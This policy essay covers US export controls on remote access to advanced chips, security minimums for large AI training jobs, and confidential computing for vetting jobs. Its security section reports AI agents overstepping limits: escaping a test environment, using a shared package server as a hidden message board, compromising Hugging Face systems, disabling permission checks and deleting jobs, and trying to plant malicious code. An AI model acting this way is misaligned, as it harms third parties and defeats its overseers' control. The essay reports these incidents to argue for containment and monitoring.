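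The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the seller has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that gives a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. National Law Review counts 22 embargoed countries, among them China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the license requirement by not making sure.

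As chips get faster, fewer are needed to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. It takes 758 H100s, but National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are enough, which is just over three full racks. TPP also doesn't account for how long the chips are used, so a company with 757 H100s stays under the threshold however long it runs them. On the wording that the law firms quote, a company that can use 758 H100s for one hour appears to count the same as one that has them all year. In that hour, at 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of the EU training threshold.

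An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centers count as linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Most large clouds work this way. According to the same article, the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add up the access of separate Chinese customers. For example, two unrelated companies with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their access were combined.

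The rule still applies after the chips are sold. Suppose a data center lawfully buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country, for which the owner or operator needs a license, even though the chips never move and the operator took no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, because export law's usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply here.

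### Owners, intermediaries and customers who will not answer

To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers. The checks must establish whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. National Law Review reports that BIS included this requirement to stop companies from getting around the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

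Lawyers differ on how far the license requirement extends. It depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, while the instruction on checks covers ownership or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that BIS seems to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the rule as covering any entity that people in those countries own or control. If a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singapore company, that would clearly have to come up in the check. It is much less clear whether renting to the company requires a license, and the wording that the law firms quote sets no percentage threshold like the banks' 25%.

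The check also extends to the customer's own customers. BIS wants a license when a data center serves a permitted company that is training models for a Chinese company, helping to train them, or supplying models to it. The condition on supplying models could apply very broadly. If a Korean AI company rents chips in a Thai data center and sells its finished model to a bank in Shanghai, the data center might need a license, even though no one in China uses the chips.

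If a data center can't or won't give enough information, BIS treats that as a red flag, and the seller "presumptively" knows about the prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before selling. Under an ordinary knowledge test, a seller can reduce its liability by not asking questions, but here a missing answer counts against it. This is the part of the rule most like a bank's duty, and probably the most useful for a wider safety scheme. It creates problems for honest operators, since a data center may have promised its tenants confidentiality, and some tenants may not know who all their own customers are.

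### Exceptions, the five countries and the deadline

BIS exempts compute for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network, because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that a system that includes a generative model does not qualify.

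The exception is the only part of the rule that depends on what the customer does with the chips, and it is hard to check. A provider may be able to tell training from inference by the power draw, but no experiment so far has shown that it can tell a model that ranks videos from one that writes text. Online retailers also increasingly put chatbots next to their recommendations. The provider therefore has to rely largely on the customer's word, and a customer could switch the same chips to another use overnight.

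BIS also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever will use them. It considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will judge applications case by case and consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS. Holland & Knight also describes a new license for the United Arab Emirates, although BIS names only the five countries in its summary. Companies with an American parent are exempt from the five-country license if the supplier reports the parties, quantities and processing performance for the shipments every month. That exemption doesn't cover the data-center control, so an American cloud company in Singapore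 still needs a license to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese customer.

BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. It will consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

Data centers that were already serving such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that a data center must have received the license by then, so an operator that applies in good time could still miss the deadline if officials are slow. BIS doesn't define the "significant" volume that triggers the deadline, though WilmerHale thinks it means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale also could not find which prohibition such a license would lift.

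### A Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), in Singapore's The Business Times, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. According to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), Malaysia advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed. Checking tenants against a blacklist is quick but misses any that are not listed.

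In an invented example, a Malaysian operator owns 3,000 H100s in Johor and has rented 1,000 of them to a Malaysian company since 2025. The tenant's registration papers are in order and show a local address, so it would pass a check of identity alone. But its ownership papers show that it belongs, through a Singapore holding company, to a parent in Shenzhen, which brings it under the rule. The 1,000 chips come to about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a license by 17 February 2027 to continue renting them to the tenant.

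The operator could instead limit the tenant to 757 chips, which total just under 12 million TPP. Moving the other 243 to the operator's second data center would not help if the two sites share work, because the tenant would still have access to 1,000. If the operator rented the 243 to a different Chinese company, it is unsettled whether the two customers' chips would be counted together.

The tenant might answer that its chips only rank products for an online shop. If that is true and someone files the report, the exception applies. The operator should ask the tenant to describe the system and promise in the contract to give notice of any change, but it can't confirm the answer from outside.

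Now suppose the operator wants 500 more chips for a Japanese customer. The shipment needs a license anyway, because the buyer is Malaysian. Under the wording the law firms quote, it would also need one under the data-center control, because the data center receiving the chips already serves a Chinese-owned company above the threshold. The supplier will ask for the operator's customer checks. If the tenant in Johor refuses to name its parent, the operator cannot answer, and the supplier has to presume the worst and hold back the Japanese customer's chips. That gives the operator a strong reason to drop a tenant that won't name its parent, even one with nothing to hide.

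### How the duty reaches cloud companies

BIS deals mainly with exporters, so companies pass the duty to check down the supply chain by contract. Jones Day explains that a supplier shipping chips without a license must tell the recipient that renting them out above the threshold to covered companies would require a license. National Law Review adds that suppliers should keep records of the data center's checks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators to amend their contracts with customers, who may have to change the terms they offer their own customers.

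Nvidia told data center operators in November 2026, before the rule came out, that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. That figure makes sense given an older control, which since 2023 has required sellers to get a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this control always covered chips abroad whose exclusive or primary remote user is a Chinese company, and it defines "primary" as more than half of the total compute.

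An operator that followed Nvidia's limit would comply with the older control but not necessarily with the new one. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, Chinese companies could rent 4,900 and leave 51% to others. If a single company rented all 4,900, it would have 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the new threshold. A small data center could rent all of its 700 H100s to one Chinese company and stay under the new threshold, but this would break Nvidia's limit and, on BIS's reading, the older control. An operator therefore has to check both the share of its chips rented to Chinese companies and the total TPP each company rents.

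A chip seller is also poorly placed to check customers, because it earns money from the sale, sees mostly paperwork, and cannot see what jobs the chips run. The cloud provider operating the chips has better information but depends on the seller for its next shipment. Egan and Heim propose that the provider itself check customers and report to the government. This seems sounder for a safety scheme because the provider already has the billing records.

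### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS regulates exports, and for years it held that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority over exports to cover remote access through the cloud. By asking for this authority, BIS seemed to admit that it lacked it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supports every part of the interim final rule.

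The argument in BIS's favor is that the rule applies to the chips. Export law has long let officials forbid particular uses of a product after its sale, and the regulations count a change of use, as well as a change of user, as a transfer within a country. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument looks strong for new sales, where a seller needs permission to ship and BIS can attach conditions. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns, when only the renter changes.

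BIS's claim about the past is weaker still. It says its reading of "for an entity" has applied since 2023 and that companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports earlier guidance in which BIS confirmed the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies but said bona fide data center operators need not stop using the chips they already had. A company that read this guidance alongside the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think renting was legal.

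Congress could settle most of this. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. On 18 November, WilmerHale described the bill's support as bipartisan, but it had not yet become law. If it is still pending when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to start again. Meanwhile, companies may struggle to get an answer from the courts, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export rules from much of the ordinary judicial review of regulations.

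### Nationality in place of safety

The remote access rule has most of the mechanisms that Egan and Heim wanted: a compute threshold, ownership checks, records and a way to refuse. But it uses them to screen customers by nationality. BIS justifies the rule by the danger that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and the rule treats nationality as a proxy for that danger. A Chinese-owned company that trains a weather model on 800 H100s in Malaysia needs a license, while a British company that trains a model to design toxins on 8,000 chips in the same building does not, so long as it has no Chinese or other listed owners or customers.

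A nationality test is a reasonable proxy in export control, which aims to keep a capability from particular states, but in a safety scheme it would leave out most of the customers a provider would want to ask about. Officials could consider a customer's plans when deciding on a license, but only if the nationality test had already identified that customer.

The rule also does not cover chips in American data centers because, as National Law Review points out, they have never left the country. The parent company in Shenzhen could rent the same 1,000 H100s from a data center in Virginia without a license under this rule. The 2024 proposal would at least have made the Virginia provider record who the customer was.

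## Setting a security minimum for large training jobs

A customer who passes every identity check can still have its model stolen. The scheme's security minimum addresses this risk, which customer checks may increase. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the AI company's report by the security blog rud.is, relays Anthropic's view that the incentive to steal weights grows as developers close easier routes to a powerful model, for instance by verifying customers more strictly.

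### Theft and sabotage

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief would also need the model's design, but could then remove the safeguards.

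RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used most of them against real systems. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model to a bribed employee.

RAND's study leaves out sabotage, in which someone alters the weights, the training data or the running job. A developer might unknowingly release a sabotaged model. Accidents can do similar damage. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an open-ended assignment on a sensitive cluster to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software). The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this second agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the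 company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a restricted test environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reported that the models were searching for the answer to a cybersecurity test.

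*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), traces the intrusion at Hugging Face back to OpenAI training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to be cut off from each other could write to an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board. By late May some had reached the internet through it. OpenAI discovered this on 4 July, repaired the server and resumed training, but four days later the agents had a message board again. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 13 July, and about a week later OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

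Several safeguards failed. The closed environment shared a writable service with other systems, OpenAI's monitoring missed the message board for nearly two months, and Hugging Face had no rule on the affected machines to block programs that requested excessive privileges. Because the problem began during training, a security minimum for training jobs has to cover the agents' access to other systems as well as access to the weights.

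Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents with a simpler cause. The company had switched off its models' cyber safeguards for testing, and an outside firm's misconfigured test environment let the models onto the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest of the three went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed.

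The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given its agents internet access. According to rud.is, agents acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs of one test in late July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A network-enforced list of permitted outside addresses might have prevented this, but stronger isolation would not have helped because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

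Tests like these may need only a few chips, so a rule that applied only during the training job would not cover them. The customer's duties should therefore extend to later tests of the model, including those run by contractors.

### What the provider and the customer each control

Cloud companies call their division of security work shared responsibility. For a large training job it looks roughly like this.

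| Area | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Guards the building and controls who enters | Vets any staff it sends there |
| Machines | Updates firmware, the software built into the hardware, and wipes machines between customers | Updates the software it installs |
| Network | Keeps customers apart and limits outside connections | Decides which connections its job needs |
| Accounts | Controls its own staff's access | Controls passwords, keys and permissions |
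| Code and agents | Normally sees neither | Reviews code and confines agents |

A security lapse by either the cloud provider or the customer can undo the other's precautions. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, many of them "neoclouds", younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. On one cluster, they could see 532 machines and other devices on a network that should have hidden other customers' equipment. Another provider's monitoring dashboard used an access key that could read every customer's records, including those of banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, they used one of their own accounts to run commands on machines belonging to another of their accounts. The same weakness exposed an unrelated company that was serving AI models to the public, and no precaution by that company's staff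 would have fixed it.

Customers can also endanger the provider. Many clusters contain network cards with their own small computer, which enforces the separation between customers. On at least one machine, the customer had a path to that computer. Reinstalling the main machine does not erase changes to the card, so a malicious customer could tamper with it and leave those changes in place for the next customer.

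A customer can also undermine its cloud provider's security through people outside the data center. According to rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key in April 2026 that gave them about two weeks of access to models including the restricted Mythos Preview. They did not get the weights, but guards and firmware updates would not have prevented this access.

Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so their findings do not give a failure rate. Frontier laboratories also usually rent whole machines and restrict the operator's access, which removes some of the risks of sharing. But laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from neoclouds, and whole machines still share buildings, and often networks, with other customers' machines. Layers of defence can limit the harm from a single mistake. On several providers' machines,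 the testers broke out of a container, a lightweight wrapper around a program, but were still inside a virtual machine, a stronger barrier that they did not try to break.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
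| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, hardware protection of weights in use, four layers |
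| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production, eight layers |

RAND interviewed about 30 experts to help draw up the measures. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and warned that its lists of measures were not a complete standard. A government could use the levels as goals, but it would have to write the requirements itself.

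The leading companies aim for around the middle of the scale. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations don't show what security Google has achieved. Under the framework, Google can also accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models.

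Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3 on its own scale, cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to rud.is. They exclude sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown methods of attack. That puts Anthropic close to RAND's SL3 but probably short of it, since SL3 includes insiders. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop the attackers it excludes. Its public report lists ten controls on access to weights, but the company has redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which, so a compute provider could not use a report like this to decide whom to admit.

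Both companies give the same reason for not promising more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, reports Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Google likewise expects its recommended security levels to do little good unless the whole field adopts them. A company that accepts slower research for the sake of security can fall behind one that doesn't. This disadvantage is the best argument for a compulsory minimum, because every developer renting chips for a large job would have to accept the same trade-off.

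### Three candidates for the minimum

The United States already certifies cloud services that its agencies use, through FedRAMP. Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, providers seek certification in one of four classes, A to D. The consultancy Elevate Consult writes in *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms* that Class D replaces the old High baseline. It stresses that a class describes the depth and quality of the provider's evidence, not how secure the service is. Basing the minimum on FedRAMP would save effort because assessors and procedures already exist. But FedRAMP certifies the cloud service, so it covers the provider's share of the security work and leaves out most of the customer's, including what the customer's agents can do.

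The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule went further. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* used FedRAMP High as the baseline for approved data center operators abroad and required an accredited outside assessor to certify compliance every year. Operators also needed a guard patrol or intrusion alarm at all hours, windowless server rooms, vetted staff and a program against insider threats. They had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organisation used.

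The most inventive condition concerned the speed at which data leave. Operators had to limit every connection through which someone could reach the weights to the rate its legitimate work required. If that rate would still let a thief extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-reviewed interface. For a weights file of 2 terabytes, the limit works out as follows:

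2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

An ordinary data center link of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the same file in 27 minutes, so the limit would slow a thief greatly. But 127,000 bytes is only about 21,000 English words, and a popular chatbot can send more than that every second. A speed limit therefore suits a training cluster better than a public service, where the narrow interface matters more. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful at little cost, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

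The conditions also had gaps. They applied only to companies seeking a particular export status, so a company could run a data center in Virginia without meeting them. BIS made the integrity of the weights a high priority, which helps against sabotage. But it wrote the conditions before the 2026 incidents and did not require operators to test whether agents could escape.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the top level of RAND's scale, covering AI data centers that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states. It may guide later government requirements, but a minimum that no developer can meet would stop all large training jobs or, more likely, lead officials to exempt everyone.

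SL3 is the most plausible minimum today, with the Diffusion Rule's conditions as a starting text and added requirements for containing agents. SL2 is too weak because it leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. SL4 would protect against many more state operations, but it requires changes to data centers and working methods that could take years. A government could announce SL4 as a later requirement so that providers build new sites with it in mind.

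### An admission checklist

Under the checklist below, a provider would release the chips for a job above the compute threshold only after an accredited outside assessor had confirmed every item. The provider should not assess the items it is responsible for, and it has a financial reason to be lenient about the customer's.

| Requirement | Who meets it | How the assessor verifies it |
|---|---|---|
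| Guards or locks protect the site at all times, and staff log every entry | Provider | Inspects the site and sends testers who try to get in |
| All software and firmware meet current minimum versions | Both | Runs an automated scan daily and compares it with published security notices |
| Machines and network cards are clean before a new customer arrives | Provider | Plants a harmless marker, returns the machine and checks that the marker has gone |
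| Customers cannot see or reach each other | Provider | Rents two accounts and tries to reach one from the other |
| Weights stay encrypted on dedicated devices with limited outgoing data | Both | Tries to copy out a dummy file of the same size |
| Access to weights needs two people's approval and hardware security keys | Customer | Tries to gain access with one person's credentials and samples the logs |
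| Staff with access pass background checks, and an insider-threat team reviews unusual behaviour | Both | Samples personnel records and stages an insider attempt |
| Agents reach only listed services and cannot write to shared ones | Customer sets the list; provider enforces it | Runs a harmless test program that tries every connection |
| Logs cover every agent, and no agent can alter or disable them | Customer | Stages an incident and measures how long detection takes |
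| Both sides can stop the job quickly and warn affected outsiders | Both | Holds a drill before the job starts and every year after |

Several of these tests copy methods that worked in practice for Nanos and colleagues, who demonstrated the worst isolation fault using two of their own accounts and checked for many others by comparing software versions with public security notices. The version check has to run daily because a yearly audit would miss most of the problem. Only a handful of the providers they tested tracked security notices automatically, and most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Even Microsoft's Azure, which they rate highly, ran an outdated Nvidia driver in one environment.

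The items on agents should apply again before each risky test, since one wrong setting can open a closed environment. Full logging would also be new for many customers. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors checked every output of some internal agents, but the monitor that examined both prompts and outputs covered only 0.2% of some other agent traffic. The customer can use software to review complete logs, but staff would still have to investigate what it flags. Anthropic's pipeline sends its researchers about 50 cases a week.

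Some items are much easier to verify than others. An assessor can test whether a connection is open, but a background check cannot rule out an employee accepting a bribe next year. An agent might also find a way out that the test program did not try. Passing the checklist would therefore show that the customer had closed the known gaps, which several well-funded organisations had not done in 2026.

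### The cost for universities and small firms

RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. A developer can reach SL1 largely by using a modern cloud and turning on its standard protections. SL3 requires specialist staff, repeated attack exercises and restrictions that slow researchers down. A university department could not meet SL3 for an ordinary experiment.

The usual reply, that the minimum would apply only to very large jobs, is strong at the American training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but weaker at the European one of 10²⁵. Suppose renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and meeting the customer's half of the checklist adds $3 million to a run's cost. A 90-day run at the American threshold would cost about $140 million in chips, so security would add about 2%. At the European threshold, the chips would cost $14 million and security would add 21%. Hardly any university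 spends even $14 million on one run, but a start-up or a national research consortium might.

If a provider had to bring a whole data center up to SL3, it might raise prices for its other customers, such as a student renting one chip in the same building. The rule should let providers set aside a section for large jobs, as long as its network is really separate. Small providers might still stop taking large jobs, which would leave those jobs to a few giant companies. But many of the faults that Nanos and colleagues found came from old software and wrong settings, and fixing these mainly takes staff time, not new buildings. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency's data fixed the fault within a week.

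A consortium that plans to publish its weights could also object that it would be paying to guard something it will soon give away. The Diffusion Rule exempted intentional publication, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that its export controls on weights did not cover open-weight models. The scheme could drop its secrecy requirements for such a consortium once the decision to publish was final. It should keep the protections against sabotage and the limits on agents, because a tampered model would spread to everyone who downloaded it.

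## Checking jobs while keeping customers' data private

The better a cloud protects a customer's code, data and weights, the less its operator can check. Most clouds encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with them, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. While a job runs, the operating system, the cloud's administrative tools and anyone who has taken control of either can read the machine's memory. Similarly, *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, notes that a company running inference on its own servers can read basically everything its users send.

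Confidential computing closes this gap by also protecting data during processing. It makes theft by a dishonest administrator much harder, which is why RAND includes it among the measures for SL4. But it also keeps the provider from learning what the job does. The provider could still check its billing records and power meters, but it couldn't open a customer's files to investigate a suspicion. Heim and colleagues had trusted execution environments in mind as the special hardware for proving a few facts about a job.

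### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. In a common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using keys that no software can read. Early versions protected single programs that developers had to write specially, but newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside.

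Hiding the contents isn't enough, because the software inside could send the data out again. The customer therefore needs attestation, a signed hardware report that proves which software is running. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the parts, which work together like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip company builds a unique secret key into each chip. It also issues certificates, so that others can recognise signatures from a genuine chip.
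2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures each layer of software as it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip combines each hash with the earlier ones, so software that loads later can't erase the record.
3. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a new random number. The chip puts this number, the measurements and its firmware version into a report and signs it. The random number stops the operator from passing off an old report as a new one.
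4. The person checking verifies the signature against the chip company's certificate, compares the measurements with those of the expected software, and makes sure the firmware has no known flaws.
5. If everything matches, that person releases the key that decrypts the data, in a form that only this protected environment can use. If anything differs, the key stays where it is and the operator has only an encrypted file.

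Without the last step, a bad report would be no more than a warning. With it, the wrong software never gets the data.

Customers can get help with the checking. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a setup in which Intel's separate attestation service examines the report and confirms that the encryption key belongs to the protected environment. AI jobs need a further check because GPUs do most of the arithmetic, while the main processor only coordinates the work. Nvidia's H100 therefore has its own key and produces its own report, which software on the main processor can add to the machine's report.

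### Private clouds already in use

Apple has offered a service of this kind since 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose software measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple can add to this log but can't remove an entry without someone noticing. The servers delete each request after answering it. They have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so Apple's staff can't see users' data even during an outage. An outside company relays the requests and hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard for someone who has broken into one server to direct a particular person's requests to it.

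Apple also publishes the software for inspection, and it photographs the servers' components at high resolution during manufacture to detect tampering. It has since extended the service to Google's data centers and Nvidia's GPUs. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two independent hardware vendors. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

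Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Google's Gemini models. Programs on different servers check each other's credentials before they exchange data. A server receives a secret key only after passing attestation, and users' devices connect only to servers that can show they hold the key. Google says its staff cannot access users' data even in an emergency. In the first release, Google let outside auditors examine the software and published hashes of it, but had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

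*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a design rather than a running service. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, says the design is meant to protect both model weights and users' data. According to elsiejang1, the design assumes that attackers fully control every machine in the system, so the protection has to extend to the AI chip. For AI chips without their own trusted execution environment, the paper presents a fallback that relies on the main processor, but describes this approach as not fully secure.

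All three projects protect data from outsiders and from the operator. None enforces rules on AI, and a server of this kind would run a dangerous model as privately as a harmless one if its owner approved the software. Meta's service for WhatsApp goes slightly further. perfectforward reports in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* that a model in a separate protected environment checks whether message summaries meet Meta's standards. The check examines private content without showing it to Meta's staff, which is close to what a compute provider would need to check customers' jobs.

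### Using the same tools to vet jobs

Gloria Z proposes applying rules to the software that handles the data rather than to the data itself. The rules could require a company to run an inference program that passes every request through a safety filter, records the compute it uses and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. An auditor would review the program's code, then use attestation to confirm that the servers run exactly that program. Neither the auditor nor the provider would need to read anyone's conversations.

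Heim and colleagues thought a customer training a model might be able to prove that it had or hadn't used a certain dataset, or that the model had obtained a particular result in a test. They found this less well explored than auditing finished models. One method for verifying training data still required the customer to show sensitive data to the person checking.

A zero-knowledge proof is a purely mathematical alternative to trusted hardware. It can prove that a certain model produced an answer and reveal nothing else, and it doesn't require trusting a chip company. But Gloria Z notes that it slows inference by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, a one-second answer would take almost 17 minutes, so trusted hardware is currently the only practical candidate for large jobs.

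### An example: staying under a FLOP limit

Suppose a drug company wants to train a language model on public text and its own unpublished research. Its provider has to make sure that the run stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold. The model has 34 billion weights and will learn from 20 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

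6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run would take about 60 days on 2,000 chips as fast as an H100, at 40% utilisation. At full speed, the same chips could perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so nobody can tell from the bill whether the company kept to the limit.

Before the run, an accredited reviewer reads the training program's code to check that it counts its own operations, stops before the limit, and sends out only the count and the encrypted weights. The limit must be part of the measured software, or the company could change it in a settings file without changing the hash. The program also has to start from random weights or from saved weights with a signed count of earlier training. Otherwise the company could do part of the training elsewhere and declare only the rest. The reviewer then publishes the hash of the approved program.

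The company encrypts its data before uploading it and keeps the key on its own server. The provider starts the program, and every machine produces a signed report covering its processor and GPUs. If a measurement in any report differs from the approved one, the provider stops the job. The company's server makes the same comparison so that the company can be sure the program won't copy its research to the provider. Once every report matches, the server releases the key and training begins.

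Every hour the program adds its running count to a log, signed with a key that exists only inside the protected environment. At the end it produces a signed statement containing the hash of the program, the total of 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations and a hash of the finished weights, which a later approval of the model could refer to. The provider compares the total with its own billing record of 2.88 million chip-hours and gets a utilisation of 40%, which is plausible. If the program had counted only 10²⁴ operations, utilisation would have been about 10%, and the provider would have reason to ask how the rest of the chip time was used.

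| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The customer's identity, the chip-hours, the approved program's hash and the total FLOP | The research data and the weights |
| Reviewer | The training program's code | The research data and the weights |
| Regulator | The final statement, if it has grounds to ask for it | The code, the research data and the weights |

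The reviewer does see the code, which can reveal training methods that many developers count among their most valuable secrets. Gloria Z leaves open whether a company could hide such parts of its software without making the review worthless. Hiding the weights and data would weaken the review less, because the program performs the same kinds of operations whatever their values. A company could choose its reviewer from several accredited firms, as it does with financial auditors, but it would still have to show the code to one of them.

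No one has demonstrated this on a frontier training run. In 2024 Heim and colleagues said that such proofs still needed full validation in production. Two years later, Gloria Z reported promising results from research prototypes that ran a small model on the main processor, but said that tests with frontier models were still needed.

### What attestation cannot prove

The drug company's final statement would look the same if its data had consisted of instructions for growing dangerous viruses. Attestation cannot prove that a model is safe, because it identifies the software that ran, and the same training program can produce a harmless model or a harmful one. The company could run a safety test inside the protected environment and have the hardware sign the score. The signature would prove that the model got that score, but people would still have to judge whether the test can detect the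 dangers they care about.

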